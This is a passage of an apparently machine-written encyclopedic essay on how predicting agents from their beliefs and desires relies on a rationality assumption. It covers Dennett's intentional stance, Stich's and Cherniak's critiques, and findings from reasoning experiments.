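# The Rationality Assumption in Predicting Limited and Error-Prone Agents

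## What is intentional prediction, and where does it assume rationality?

Intentional prediction is forecasting what a person, an animal or a machine will do from what it believes and wants. For example, a driver who sees a cyclist look over one shoulder and drift towards the middle of the road expects a turn and slows down. The driver can predict this without knowing anything about the cyclist's muscles or nerves, by supposing that the cyclist wants to turn, believes the road is clear, and will act sensibly on that desire and belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Precis of the intentional stance*, called this general strategy the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance attributes beliefs and desires to a system, then predicts that it will do whatever would be rational for an agent that had them. The rationality assumption is the premise that links the attributed beliefs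 and desires to the predicted act.

No real agent strictly satisfies the rationality assumption. People and machines have limited time and memory, some of their errors are systematic, and some of these agents have outright faults. Intentional prediction still works at least much of the time, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about why it works and how much rationality it requires. Psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of agents that choose well but not perfectly, partly to predict what the agents will do and partly to infer what they want.

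### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) develops intentional prediction through the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move.

The opponent could predict the machine's move from physics, by taking its exact physical state, adding the energy from each keystroke, and applying the laws of nature to work out what it will print. Dennett called this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but it involves more variables than any calculator could handle, so people use it only for simpler predictions, especially about breakdowns, such as that a flooded computer won't respond.

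An opponent who has the program can ignore the physics and follow the instructions step by step. This is the design stance, and it predicts the move correctly as long as nothing breaks. People constantly use it for machines whose insides they have never seen. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that most of us can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But the design stance predicts only designed behaviour, so we would need physics to predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

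By 1971 the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to follow in this way. An opponent is left to work out which move would be good, given the rules, the aim of winning and the position, and to expect that move. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is optimal. "Rational" here means only optimally designed relative to some goals, constraints and information.

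An opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a chess machine can narrow down its likely moves, even without being able to tell which one it will play. A typical position offers many legal moves, of which Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Prediction can still fail because the opponent has misjudged the machine's goals or information, because no single move is best, or because the opponent is worse than the machine at finding the best move. The last reason is now the usual one. Chess programs overtook every human player long ago, so an amateur playing one can be nearly certain of the result but can hardly predict the program's next move.

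None of the three stances is uniquely correct. In Dennett's example, the person playing a chess computer can switch freely between them, taking the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to rewrite it, and the physical stance to repair it. Taking the intentional stance does not commit anyone to the view that the computer has a mind, since the calculation comes out the same whether one speaks of its beliefs or its stored information. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a chess program to explain the intentional stance to readers mainly interested in chatbots.

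### Dennett's recipe

*True Believers* contains the fullest instructions for using the stance:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Intentional prediction assumes rationality at several points, and the assumption plays a different role at each. An example from the 1971 paper illustrates these points. A mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and a piece of cheese at the hole on the right. Everyone would predict that it will go right, toward the cheese.

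The observer first works out what the mouse believes. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The mouse has its eyes open, so the observer concludes that it believes there is a cat on the left. This assumes that the mouse forms beliefs properly from its evidence. Dennett admitted that the rule attributes slightly too much, because everyone forgets things, and that it leaves out false beliefs. Attributing a false belief requires explaining how it arose, and the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool may be right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

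The predictor next attributes desires. The mouse wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. For people, Dennett listed survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment, and then whatever they believe to be the best means to these. A bizarre or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, much as a false belief does. Expecting agents to have particular desires assumes more than most theories of rationality do. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with each other, whatever they are.

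The recipe does not list inference as a separate step, but predicting what the mouse will do requires it. The mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. Unless it combines these beliefs, an observer cannot use them to predict where it will run. Dennett argued that the same holds for any system. If an observer cannot suppose that a system believes what follows from its beliefs, the observer cannot rule out that it will do something "utterly stupid", and so has no predictive power. Much of the case for the rationality assumption rests on this argument, but it shows only that an agent must draw some of the conclusions that its beliefs support, not all of them. The agent must above all draw those that bear on what it is about to do, which for the mouse takes one short inference.

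The observer also assumes that the agent will choose in line with its conclusions. A mouse could see the cat, want to live, and conclude that going left is a bad idea, but still go left.

The recipe leaves it to a further theory to specify exactly what the agent ought to believe, want and do. Dennett hoped for a general theory of rationality, related to decision theory, game theory and the logic of knowledge. Stich (2011) observed in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper from 1981, that we have to rely on common sense until such a theory is developed. There is still no such theory. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents, describes the stance as assuming rationality while leaving the theory of rationality open.

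### Starting from perfection

In *True Believers*, Dennett tells observers to start by assuming that even an imperfect agent is perfectly rational, then revise downward as circumstances dictate. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes two things that contradict each other. Infinitely many things follow from anyone's beliefs, but Dennett thought the starting point was still usable because the observer only needs to assume that the agent reaches the conclusions that matter to its current situation.

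The 1971 paper adds that people revise their assumptions in a certain order when a prediction fails. They first suspect that the agent lacks some information, perhaps because it did not hear a remark or does not speak English. They may also suspect that they have misjudged how much the agent cares about one thing compared with another. They doubt its rationality only after that. If a creature turns out to reason well about food and badly about rivals, the observer can replace the general rule of inference with a separate rule for each subject the creature reasons well about. Each such change makes prediction more cumbersome. After enough of them, Dennett wrote, the observer has given up the rationality assumption and is predicting from the design stance.

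The instruction fixes a starting point and a direction, but not how far one can lower the standard of rationality and still attribute beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that cases of irrationality and of limited powers of inference raise "particularly knotty problems", and he set them aside, though these cases matter most for predicting real agents. The reprinted text refers readers to Christopher Cherniak, who had proposed a weaker standard of rationality.

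### Limits, biases and bugs

"Imperfectly rational" covers several different troubles, and they call for different repairs.

A shopper adds up the prices in a full basket while walking to the till, loses track after the eighth item and guesses the rest. This is a limit, meaning that the shopper has too little time or memory for the task. The error goes away if the shopper has a pencil and a quiet minute.

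A commuter who allows twenty minutes every morning for a thirty-minute journey has a bias, an error with a regular direction. The commuter would still allow twenty minutes after stopping to reconsider. But a colleague who has noticed the pattern can predict the late arrival to within a few minutes.

An alarm clock rings at every hour except midnight, because a programming bug makes it treat 00:00 as "no alarm set". The failure happens every time the alarm is set for midnight, but nobody could predict it just from knowing what an alarm clock is for.

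The boundaries are not sharp. Someone with too little time may use a rule of thumb that errs in one direction, so the limit produces a bias. The separation is still useful, and part of it appears in work on inferring people's goals from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists specific biases, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, separately from limited mental capacity, which leads to forgetfulness, short-sighted planning and false beliefs.

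Bugs are the most obvious problem for the intentional stance. Suppose a counter in a chess program overflows at move forty and the program plays the first legal move on its list. An opponent who predicts the program's moves by asking which are good will get this one wrong, because the aims of chess give no reason to expect it. Someone who has read the code will get it right. A bug therefore seems to force a return to the design stance, provided that "design" means the program as written and not the program its author had in mind. If a chip burns out, the machine departs from the written program too, and Dennett held that only the physical stance can predict that sort of malfunction.

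Some bugs do not force the observer to abandon intentional prediction. If a typing error in a chess program sets the value of a knight at thirty pawns instead of three, an opponent who knows nothing of the code will soon notice that the machine gives up almost anything to keep its knights, and will predict it very well by attributing an odd desire to it. The fault is in the design, but a revised intentional description still captures it. Intentional prediction still works when some stable set of beliefs and desires makes sense of the faulty behaviour. For the overflowing counter, nobody could have guessed such a set in advance.

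### Policy, reward function and planner

Computer scientists describe the same situation with three terms. A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each act in each situation. A planner is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function, and π is the policy.

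For example, a woman either walks to work or takes the bus. On dry days, walking is worth 0.8 to her and the bus 0.2; on wet days, walking is worth −0.4 and the bus 0.1. A planner that always picks the option with the higher value produces the policy "walk when it is dry, take the bus when it is wet". Given the same wants, a planner that treats every day as dry produces "always walk". In longer problems, where one act changes the situation for the next, planners also differ in how far they look ahead.

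The planner contains all of the agent's limits, biases and bugs, as well as its false beliefs. Dennett grouped beliefs with desires and had rationality connect them, but here only the desires are separate, and everything else goes into the planner. The rationality assumption is therefore a claim about the planner, and ideal rationality is the claim that the planner always finds the best policy for the reward function it receives. An observer can see only what the agent does, and must infer both its desires and its planner.

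### False or empty

One of the two objections critics have raised to the rationality assumption is that it is false. People contradict themselves, miss consequences that are obvious once someone points them out, and make arithmetic mistakes. Stich objected that a theory of ideally rational believers cannot account for such people.

The other objection is that the assumption is empty. An observer can call a man rational for standing under a tree in the rain by supposing that he wants to stay dry, or for standing in the open by supposing that he wants to get wet. If the observer may choose the desire after seeing the act, nothing the man does can count against his rationality. Dennett attributed a similar suspicion to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought talk of beliefs and desires too easy to fit to any data. Dennett agreed that such talk is "vacuous as psychology", because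 it takes intelligence for granted and does not explain it, but he denied that it is useless for prediction. He wrote that if a thousand American mathematicians were asked for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He was ready to bet on this forecast, which could turn out wrong.

The charges that the rationality assumption is false and that it is empty must apply to different versions of it, since a claim that fits every possible behaviour cannot be false of anyone. If "rational" means that an agent draws every inference and never contradicts itself, the assumption rules out much of what people do. If the word is defined loosely enough to include everyone, the assumption may no longer rule out anything.

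## Is the assumption false of human beings?

If the rationality assumption demands ideal rationality, it is false of everyone. The philosopher Stephen Stich based his 1981 critique of Dennett on this point. On Dennett's account, an observer who attributes beliefs to someone treats that person as an ideally rational system, which cannot get a sum wrong or overlook something it knows. People do both every day, and we describe these mistakes in terms of what the person believes. Stich concluded that Dennett's idealised notion of belief could not replace the ordinary one.

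An astronaut might set the controls wrongly and send the craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and the astronaut made a mistake working out the setting by hand. Or perhaps the astronaut saw an asteroid through the window, knew that its gravity was pulling on the craft, and forgot to allow for it. Both explanations are ordinary, and in both the astronaut missed a conclusion that followed from things he or she already believed. Stich pointed out that we rely on explanations like these whenever we excuse people, blame them, or call them quick-witted or absent-minded. Anyone who adopted the idealised notion of belief would have to give up such explanations.

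Stich made the same complaint about desires, since Dennett's recipe tells the observer to attribute the desires an agent ought to have. Smith is so allergic to chocolate that one taste gives him painful hives for a week, yet after staring at a chocolate bar at the checkout for a minute, he buys it and eats it. Brown collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't think them very pretty, and he spends his holiday hunting for one in Nevada despite disliking the heat. Smith's desire is irrational, and although Brown's is harmless, it would be odd to insist that he ought to have it. A defender of the rationality assumption can accommodate this part of the objection more easily, because the observer only has to stop deducing people's desires from what is good for them. Decision theory doesn't rule out a taste for spiders, and anyone who knows about Brown's hobby can predict the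 trip to Nevada by assuming that he acts sensibly on it.

### The hard line

Stich found two ways of handling such cases in Dennett's writings, often in the same paper, and called them the hard line and the soft line. The hard line is to keep the ideal standard and play down how far it is from common sense. On this view, people who fall short of the standard can't be coherently described in terms of their beliefs, and the observer has to use the design stance or the physical stance instead. Dennett wrote of people who sincerely contradict themselves that "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse".

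Dennett could support the hard line by citing the order in which he thought observers revise their assumptions: they suspect missing information or unusual priorities first, and faulty reasoning last. Stich thought this "just wrong" about familiar mistakes. When a neighbourhood boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich first supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Dennett's order is right only for mistakes that we cannot imagine making ourselves.

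Another of Stich's examples uses two employees to show how much the difficulty of an inference matters. Oscar is a safety engineer whose job is to stop operations that might cause an explosion. He fails to stop one, and there is an explosion. At the inquiry, an expert testifies that Oscar's data logically implied an equation that every competent engineer recognises as a sign of danger. But Oscar has an excellent excuse, because nobody could have known that the data implied the equation until six months after the accident, when a Cambridge professor proved the theorem needed to derive it.

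Otto is a minor employee at a factory who has to memorise a few instructions, including one to order an evacuation if the red light flashes. The red light flashes and Otto does nothing. Perhaps he was asleep, had never learned the instructions, or had a sinister motive. But nobody will accept that he knew the instruction, saw the light, was paying attention, and never thought to order the evacuation.

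An ideally rational agent would have drawn both conclusions, so a theory of ideal rationality gives no reason to treat the two men differently. People ordinarily do treat them very differently, because Otto's conclusion was one easy step away. Dennett cited the philosopher W. V. Quine as an ally, but Stich thought he had misread Quine, who had held only that an *obvious* inconsistency is a sign that the observer has got someone's beliefs wrong.

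Stich traced Dennett's claim about incoherence to an ambiguity in "intentional description". If the phrase means a description of someone as an ideally rational system, of course no such description fits a person who contradicts himself. If it means an ordinary description in terms of beliefs and desires, the claim is false, because we can coherently describe the beliefs of a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

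The hard line also has trouble explaining how people successfully predict lapses. Dennett held that such predictions are in principle impossible from the intentional stance. In a footnote that Stich quotes, he conceded that we do predict lapses, as when a chess player says of an opponent, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." Dennett classed these forecasts as loose generalisations that would become design-stance predictions if anyone supported them rigorously. But the chess player does not know the opponent's design the way a programmer knows a program. The player relies on what the opponent knows, wants and is likely to overlook, and the resulting forecast is more useful than the forecast that the opponent will remember everything.

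### Does evolution make people rational?

The hard line would be easier to defend if departures from rationality were rare. Dennett suggested a reason to expect this when he said that we could take the intentional stance toward strange creatures on another planet if we had reason to think that natural selection had shaped them. He admitted that he left the reasoning vague, and *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) supplied the missing steps. True beliefs generally help an animal cope with its surroundings, so selection favours ways of reasoning that mostly lead to true beliefs. Such ways of reasoning are rational, and selection therefore favours rational reasoning.

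Stich denied that selection must favour true beliefs, and cited experiments on rats to show why. John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of a distinctive size. If they had eaten two things before falling ill, they tended to avoid the more novel one, even if they had eaten the other more recently. They behaved as though they believed that anything with that taste would make them deathly ill.

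In the laboratory the belief was false, because the radiation had caused the illness. Stich suspected that it would usually be false in the wild too, since rats catch many illnesses that have nothing to do with food. He knew of no study of what makes wild rats ill, but his argument does not depend on one. Even if most of these beliefs are false, biologists could easily explain why selection produced them.

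For example, suppose a rat loses one unit of fitness by refusing a harmless food and a hundred by eating a poisonous one. Refusing is then the better choice whenever the chance of poison is above about one in a hundred. A rat that refuses foods with a one-in-twenty chance of being poisonous is mistaken nineteen times out of twenty, but on average it still does better than a rat that eats them.

The damage to the rationality assumption depends on what we take the rat to believe. If it believes that every food it refuses is poisonous, most of those beliefs are false. If it believes only that the food might be poisonous, and strongly wants to avoid poison, refusing is the right choice according to decision theory. Or it may have an aversion to the food and no belief at all. Stich anticipated this last reply and answered that selection could produce over-cautious inference as easily as over-cautious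 eating. This possibility defeats the claim that selection guarantees mostly true beliefs, but it doesn't show how often human inference is over-cautious.

Stich also denied that a way of reasoning is rational just because it usually gives the right answer. One species of toad learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede, yet the same toad will keep swallowing metal pellets that an experimenter rolls past it until it is too full to jump. Its rule for choosing food works well in its normal habitat but badly in the experiment. Stich granted that nobody quite knows what counts as rational for a toad, but he thought people did something similar. They expect causes to resemble their effects, so that great events must have great causes. This habit may have served hunter-gatherers well enough, but it is a bad way to look for the causes of cancer.

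Defining "rational" as whatever natural selection favours would protect the assumption from these objections, but make it harder to use. Evolved creatures would be rational by definition, except when they malfunctioned. However, an observer could no longer use logic and decision theory to work out what a creature should believe or do, because selection sometimes favours reasoning that violates both. The observer would have to study the creature's body, habitat and history instead. As Stich pointed out, we take the intentional stance precisely when such detailed study is impractical.

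### What people do in reasoning experiments

Psychologists had meanwhile been measuring how people reason. The best-known test is the selection task of Peter Wason, which he and Philip Johnson-Laird studied in many versions. In the version that Stich describes, they showed people four cards, each with one half covered:

1. The left half shows a circle.
2. The left half shows no circle.
3. The right half shows a circle.
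4. The right half shows no circle.

The participants had to decide whether every one of these cards with a circle on its left half also had one on its right half. They had to name, all at once, the cards whose covered halves they needed to see. The correct answer is the first and the fourth, because only those two could have a circle on the left and none on the right, which would break the rule. The third card cannot break the rule, whatever is on its left.

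Of 128 university students, five (about 4%) got this right. The most common errors were naming the first and third cards, or the first alone. Sometimes the experimenters then uncovered the first and fourth cards, revealing a circle under each cover. Many participants agreed that the fourth card broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first.

Wason and Johnson-Laird's colleagues got very different results with a more realistic rule. They showed people envelopes and asked which ones they had to turn over to check the rule "If it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d is five old British pence). The problem has the same logical form as the one with circles, but 22 of 24 people solved it.

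The poor results with abstract material are among the more dependable findings in the psychology of reasoning. Stich reported that they persisted despite large changes in design and wording, including a version with vowels and even numbers on envelopes, and later researchers have reproduced them many times. The improvement with realistic material is less dependable. A note in Stich's paper refers readers to work by Richard Griggs and James Cox, who called the effect "elusive" in their title. They found that the postal rule did not help American students, who had no experience with such a rule, but that similar students did well with a rule about the legal drinking age. Making a problem concrete is therefore not enough by itself, and what people already know about rules of that kind also seems to matter.

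An observer who assumed ideal rationality would have predicted the wrong answer for 123 of the 128 students. An observer who had seen the experiment before would have done much better, because the mistakes are so regular. The results also contain some evidence of competence. Both of the common wrong answers include the first card, so the students who gave them saw that they had to check the right side when there was a circle on the left, but missed that they had to check the left side when there was no circle on the right.

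Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality profiles and asked how likely it was that the person described belonged to some group. Some participants judged simple groups, such as lawyers or Republicans, and others judged combined ones, such as Republican lawyers. When a profile sounded very like a Republican and not much like a lawyer, people rated "Republican lawyer" as significantly more likely than "lawyer". This cannot be right, since every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people judge how well the profile fits each stereotype and then average the two. If "lawyer" seems 20% likely and "Republican" 80%, averaging gives 50% for "Republican lawyer", which should be at most 20%.

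Because different people made the two judgements, this experiment alone does not show that any individual held inconsistent beliefs. But Tversky and Kahneman also found the error when the same people judged both descriptions, and it has since appeared in many other experiments. Fewer people make it when the question is worded as how many out of a hundred such people would fit each description. Stich cites a related finding by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, whose participants rated a sequence of events as more likely than the least likely event in it. People who reason like this will overestimate the chance of an accident that requires several things to go wrong in turn.

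Both experiments concern inference, but Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and a colleague tested an earlier step in Dennett's recipe, the assumption that people believe what their evidence supports. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them feedback unrelated to their performance. They told some participants that they were well above average, some that they were average, and some that they were well below. They then explained that the feedback had been fixed in advance and showed each participant the instruction sheet that specified it. On a later questionnaire, the participants who had been told they were well above average still rated their ability much higher than the average group rated theirs, and those who had been told they were well below average rated theirs lower. An observer who assumed that people drop a belief when they lose their only evidence for it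 would have predicted this result incorrectly.

### Cohen's reply

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment of this kind could show people to be incompetent at reasoning. As Stich reports the argument, we work out which inferences are correct by collecting people's immediate judgements about particular inferences and finding the simplest set of principles that fits most of them. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying competence at reasoning has to idealise the same judgements in the same way, and so will arrive at the same principles. That competence must therefore match the correct standard, since the standard is derived from it.

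Cohen accepted that people make mistakes, but he attributed them to performance, the way people use their competence on a particular occasion, when they may be inattentive or short of memory. He had in mind the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of grammar. English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences because they are tired or lose their thread, and we don't conclude from this that they don't know English.

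Stich replied with the same comparison, arguing that French speakers and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, so there is no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. If competences differ, Cohen's method produces several standards of correct inference and no way to choose among them. If each person's own standard were right for that person, some stupid inferences would be correct. A majority vote is no better, because most people may be wrong. For example, many educated people at first find it counterintuitive that an extreme result is likely to be followed by a less extreme one, which is called regression to the mean. Sensible people give up their intuition when they learn that statisticians disagree with it. Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett therefore proposed that the standard is the considered judgement of experts. On that view, it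 is no more mysterious that ordinary people reason badly about probability than that they are bad at physics.

The dispute has limited importance for prediction, because an observer wants to know which cards a student will name, and naming cards is performance. Even if Cohen was right and all 128 students had flawless competence, all but five of them gave the wrong answer. Cohen's argument may successfully defend the claim that human beings are rational animals, but it gives the observer no reason to expect rational answers from them.

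### The soft line

The alternative to the hard line is to admit that people fall well short of ideal rationality and adjust the theory. Stich called this the soft line and thought it clearly better. A theorist could start with an ideally rational system, describe a range of imperfect versions, each with particular weaknesses in memory or reasoning, and test experimentally which one best predicts a given person or species.

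Dennett had sketched how it might work. Each system has a set T of transformations, the inferences that take it from its beliefs to further beliefs. T contains every valid inference in an ideally rational system and fewer in a real one, but it cannot be empty, or the system would not count as having beliefs at all. An observer who knew a person's T could work out what else that person believed. Otto's T must include the step from "if the red light flashes, order an evacuation" and "the red light is flashing" to "order an evacuation", but Oscar's does not have to include an inference that depends on an unproved theorem.

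Yet Dennett doubted that anyone could justify choosing one set between the two extremes. He compared choosing one to adding a rule to chess under which a game still counts as legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. The comparison is good if the aim is to say how people ought to reason, because a common error is still an error, but it is much weaker if the aim is to predict them. We can expect illegal moves from a six-year-old without changing the rules of chess, and someone who has watched the child play may have a fair idea which ones to expect.

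In a later paper Dennett was more sympathetic to the soft line. He accepted that people learn generalisations about one another's beliefs and desires from experience, and correct their attributions accordingly, but he insisted that this rests on a basic framework of what agents ought to believe and want. Stich's remaining objection was to that framework. He asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, whether everyone ought to have a perfect memory, and what a frog ought to believe when a fly passes: that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that a flick of the tongue will bring something tasty. Stich thought that nobody knows the answers, and that in most such cases we scarcely know what the question means.

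This is a serious problem for any theory that tries to derive an agent's beliefs and desires from scratch. It is less serious when the observer already knows some of them, perhaps because the agent has stated them. If Otto knows the instruction, sees the light and means to do his job, it is clear enough what he should do next, even though there may be no fact about what he ought to want from life.

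### Dennett's answer to Stich

Dennett replied to these criticisms in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), which he later included in his book *The Intentional Stance*. He asked what there was to explain about the boy's wrong change. Jago (2006), who retells the story with a newspaper vendor in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, takes Dennett's point to be that if the seller simply miscalculated, we should not expect to find beliefs and desires that make sense of the mistake, because there is no rational reason for an irrational slip.

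That is fair, but it does not answer the whole of Stich's point. "He is not very good at sums" supports different predictions from "he is trying to cheat", even though it was never meant to show that the mistake was reasonable. A boy who is bad at sums will make more mistakes when the purchase is complicated. His mistakes will be against him about as often as in his favour, while a cheat's will nearly all be in the cheat's favour.

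Jago accepted Dennett's answer for pure slips but not for mistakes that come from limited resources. A chess player who has little time and can look only a few moves ahead may miss a winning series of moves. Because the player knows the rules and can see the board, they have the information needed to find the win, and Dennett's recipe predicts that they will find it every time. Yet we can give a good reason for the miss, which is that the win lay further ahead than the player could look. Jago noted that the recipe would also predict excellent marks for every first-year logic student who wants to answer correctly.

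Dennett also denied ever using "rational" in the sense that Stich attacked. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes the passage from *The Intentional Stance*: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say." Dennett did say that rationality is neither deductive closure, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, nor logical consistency. If so, missing a consequence of their beliefs does not by itself make the astronaut or the students in Wason's experiment counterexamples.

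The denial is hard to reconcile with *True Believers*, where Dennett told observers to begin by assuming both. He could say that this was a convenient first guess, not a definition. But then the observer needs some other account of what a rational agent will do, and Dennett declined to supply one. Datteri concluded that attributing rationality in Dennett's sense to a system does not lead to precise predictions about it unless someone fills in the details. So the reply avoids Stich's counterexamples by making the assumption much less definite.

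### What the objection defeats

Stich's objection shows that people are not ideally rational and that they don't have to be in order to have beliefs. It also weakens the case for assuming ideal rationality as a first guess. The guess works on easy problems, where a person with ordinary abilities will give the same answer as an ideal reasoner, but on harder ones it can be wrong nearly every time. The observer would do better to start by asking how difficult the inference is. Ideal rationality may still be useful for working out what people's beliefs commit them to, as Jago suggests. We can then point out a consequence they have missed and expect them either to accept it or to change their minds.

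The experiments themselves depend on a modest rationality assumption, so the objection does not defeat every such assumption. Psychologists assume that people act sensibly on their conclusions, even when they reason badly. When they conclude that a student who names the first and third cards has reasoned badly, they assume that the student understood the question, wanted to answer it correctly, and named the cards he or she believed to be necessary. If students often named cards at random, or named the ones they thought irrelevant, psychologists could learn nothing from the answers about how students reason.

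Something similar holds outside the laboratory. In *Agency without rationality*, Bortolotti (2018) argues that superstition, prejudice and a reluctance to change one's mind do not stop us from predicting people from their beliefs and desires. On this view, agents aspire to rational beliefs but can be agents without them. A traveller who thinks thirteen is unlucky has no good evidence for it. We can still predict that the traveller will avoid row thirteen on a plane, but only by assuming that he or she will act sensibly on the belief.

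Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, accept that people ought to hold their beliefs rationally, but deny that they must be even partly rational to have beliefs at all. They may be right about what it takes to have a belief, but prediction is a separate matter. If Otto believed that the light was flashing and that he must order an evacuation, and wanted to do his duty, but was still as likely to water the plants as to raise the alarm, knowing his beliefs would not help anyone to predict him. An observer could do better only by learning the pattern of his failures or, as Stich preferred, by asking what someone similar to the observer would do in Otto's place.

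## How much rationality is enough for prediction?

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) uses a Sherlock Holmes story to ask how rational people must be for others to predict them from their beliefs and desires. In "A Scandal in Bohemia", Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden in a room. He waits until she is in the next room, has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and watches her run in and take the photograph from its hiding place. Holmes assumes that she wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and takes smoke as a sign of fire. He also assumes that she will put these beliefs together within a few seconds and act on them. He doesn't have to assume that she is good at logic or that her other beliefs are consistent.

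### Between no rationality and ideal rationality

Cherniak argued for a middle standard by ruling out both extremes. One extreme is a theory that requires no rationality and says people believe exactly the statements they would affirm. Suppose Holmes's opponent would sincerely affirm that the photograph is precious, that fire would destroy it, and that the room is on fire. Under this theory, she has all three beliefs even if she then does nothing to save the photograph. Holmes could use her beliefs to predict how she would answer certain questions, but not what else she would do.

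At the other extreme, ideal rationality requires people to perform every act that is "apparently appropriate", meaning that it would tend to satisfy their desires according to their own beliefs. Nobody can meet this standard because we all have limited time and mental capacity, which Cherniak called the finitary predicament. Even a creature that could use the resources of an entire galaxy until the end of the universe would be finite, so it would be in the same predicament.

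He later calculated how few beliefs it takes to reach these limits. One way to check a set of beliefs for contradictions is to go through every combination of true and false, and each extra belief doubles the number of combinations. Even if a computer could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, checking 138 logically independent beliefs would take more than twenty billion years.

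If having beliefs required ideal rationality, nobody would have any, and Holmes could not have used his opponent's beliefs to predict what she would do. Yet people make such predictions constantly. Cherniak remarked that he often bet his life on such a prediction when he stepped onto a pedestrian crossing in front of a driver. He concluded that the standard we use must lie between ideal rationality and none at all.

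This is a strong argument against requiring ideal rationality, but the case for a lower limit is less secure. Stich agreed with Cherniak about the upper limit and thought it would have to be much lower than almost anyone had supposed. But he doubted that a creature must have some minimal ability to reason before its beliefs and desires can help predict its behaviour. He did not press the point, but the argument does have a gap here, because observers may not need any standard of rationality if they have another way to predict behaviour from beliefs.

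### The conditions for minimal rationality

Cherniak stated three conditions that an agent must meet to have a given set of beliefs and desires:

1. Action: it would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the acts that are apparently appropriate.
2. Inference: it would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate.
3. Consistency: if contradictions arose among its beliefs, it would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of them.

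The condition on action is too easy to meet. A toy car that drives around at random will eventually reach its charger, the front door and the cat's bowl, so it could pass as wanting any of them. Cherniak therefore also required "negative rationality", meaning that the agent must not attempt too many acts that are inappropriate given its beliefs and desires. The toy fails this requirement because it spends most of its time driving away from whatever it supposedly wants. The word "would" in the condition also matters, because an agent that really wants to reach the charger would still head for it if someone moved the charger to another room.

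The inference condition follows from the one on action. Suppose a man believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he is standing below the dam. He doesn't want to drown. If he never concludes that the dam will break, he may still run away on a whim, but he cannot run away because of these beliefs.

To meet this condition, an agent must be able both to choose which inferences to attempt and to carry them out. Someone could reason faultlessly from "it is raining" to "it is raining and it is raining", and go on adding copies without ever inferring anything useful. Cherniak called such a person a "heuristic imbecile" and denied that he could have beliefs. But people cannot choose every inference by reasoning about which one would be useful, because they would then have to choose that reasoning too, and so on without end. The choice must eventually rest on habits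 or on mechanisms that natural selection has produced.

The consistency condition supports prediction in a different way. If a person could hold any number of contradictory beliefs, they might also believe the opposite of anything the observer knew they believed, and act on that instead. If Holmes's opponent could believe both that the photograph would burn and that it was fireproof, Holmes could not tell whether she would run or stay.

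### Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. When Cherniak wrote, many people had wanted all their lives to know whether this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and nobody had found out. An ideally rational agent who accepted the axioms and wanted to know would have worked it out. Yet nobody would say that these people didn't accept the axioms, because they drew many easier conclusions from them. Failing to make an inference doesn't count against having the beliefs it starts from if the inference isn't feasible for that person.

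An idealization gives good predictions only if real cases come close to it. Physicists predict the behaviour of gases well by pretending that the molecules are perfectly elastic points, and economists have defended the perfectly rational agent in the same way. But Cherniak argued that when finding the best act is as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture, a person may be no more likely than chance to choose it. He thought that in many situations the perfectly rational agent was more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off.

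He also explained why observers seldom notice the failure. An observer who can't find the best act won't see that the agent has missed it. An amateur who predicts another amateur's chess move by looking for the best one will usually stop at a move that looks good to an amateur, so the prediction may come true even though neither of them has found the best move. People who think they are assuming ideal rationality are therefore often relying on a rough idea of which inferences are feasible. This helps explain how Dennett's advice to start from perfect rationality could seem to work.

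### What could fix a standard below perfection?

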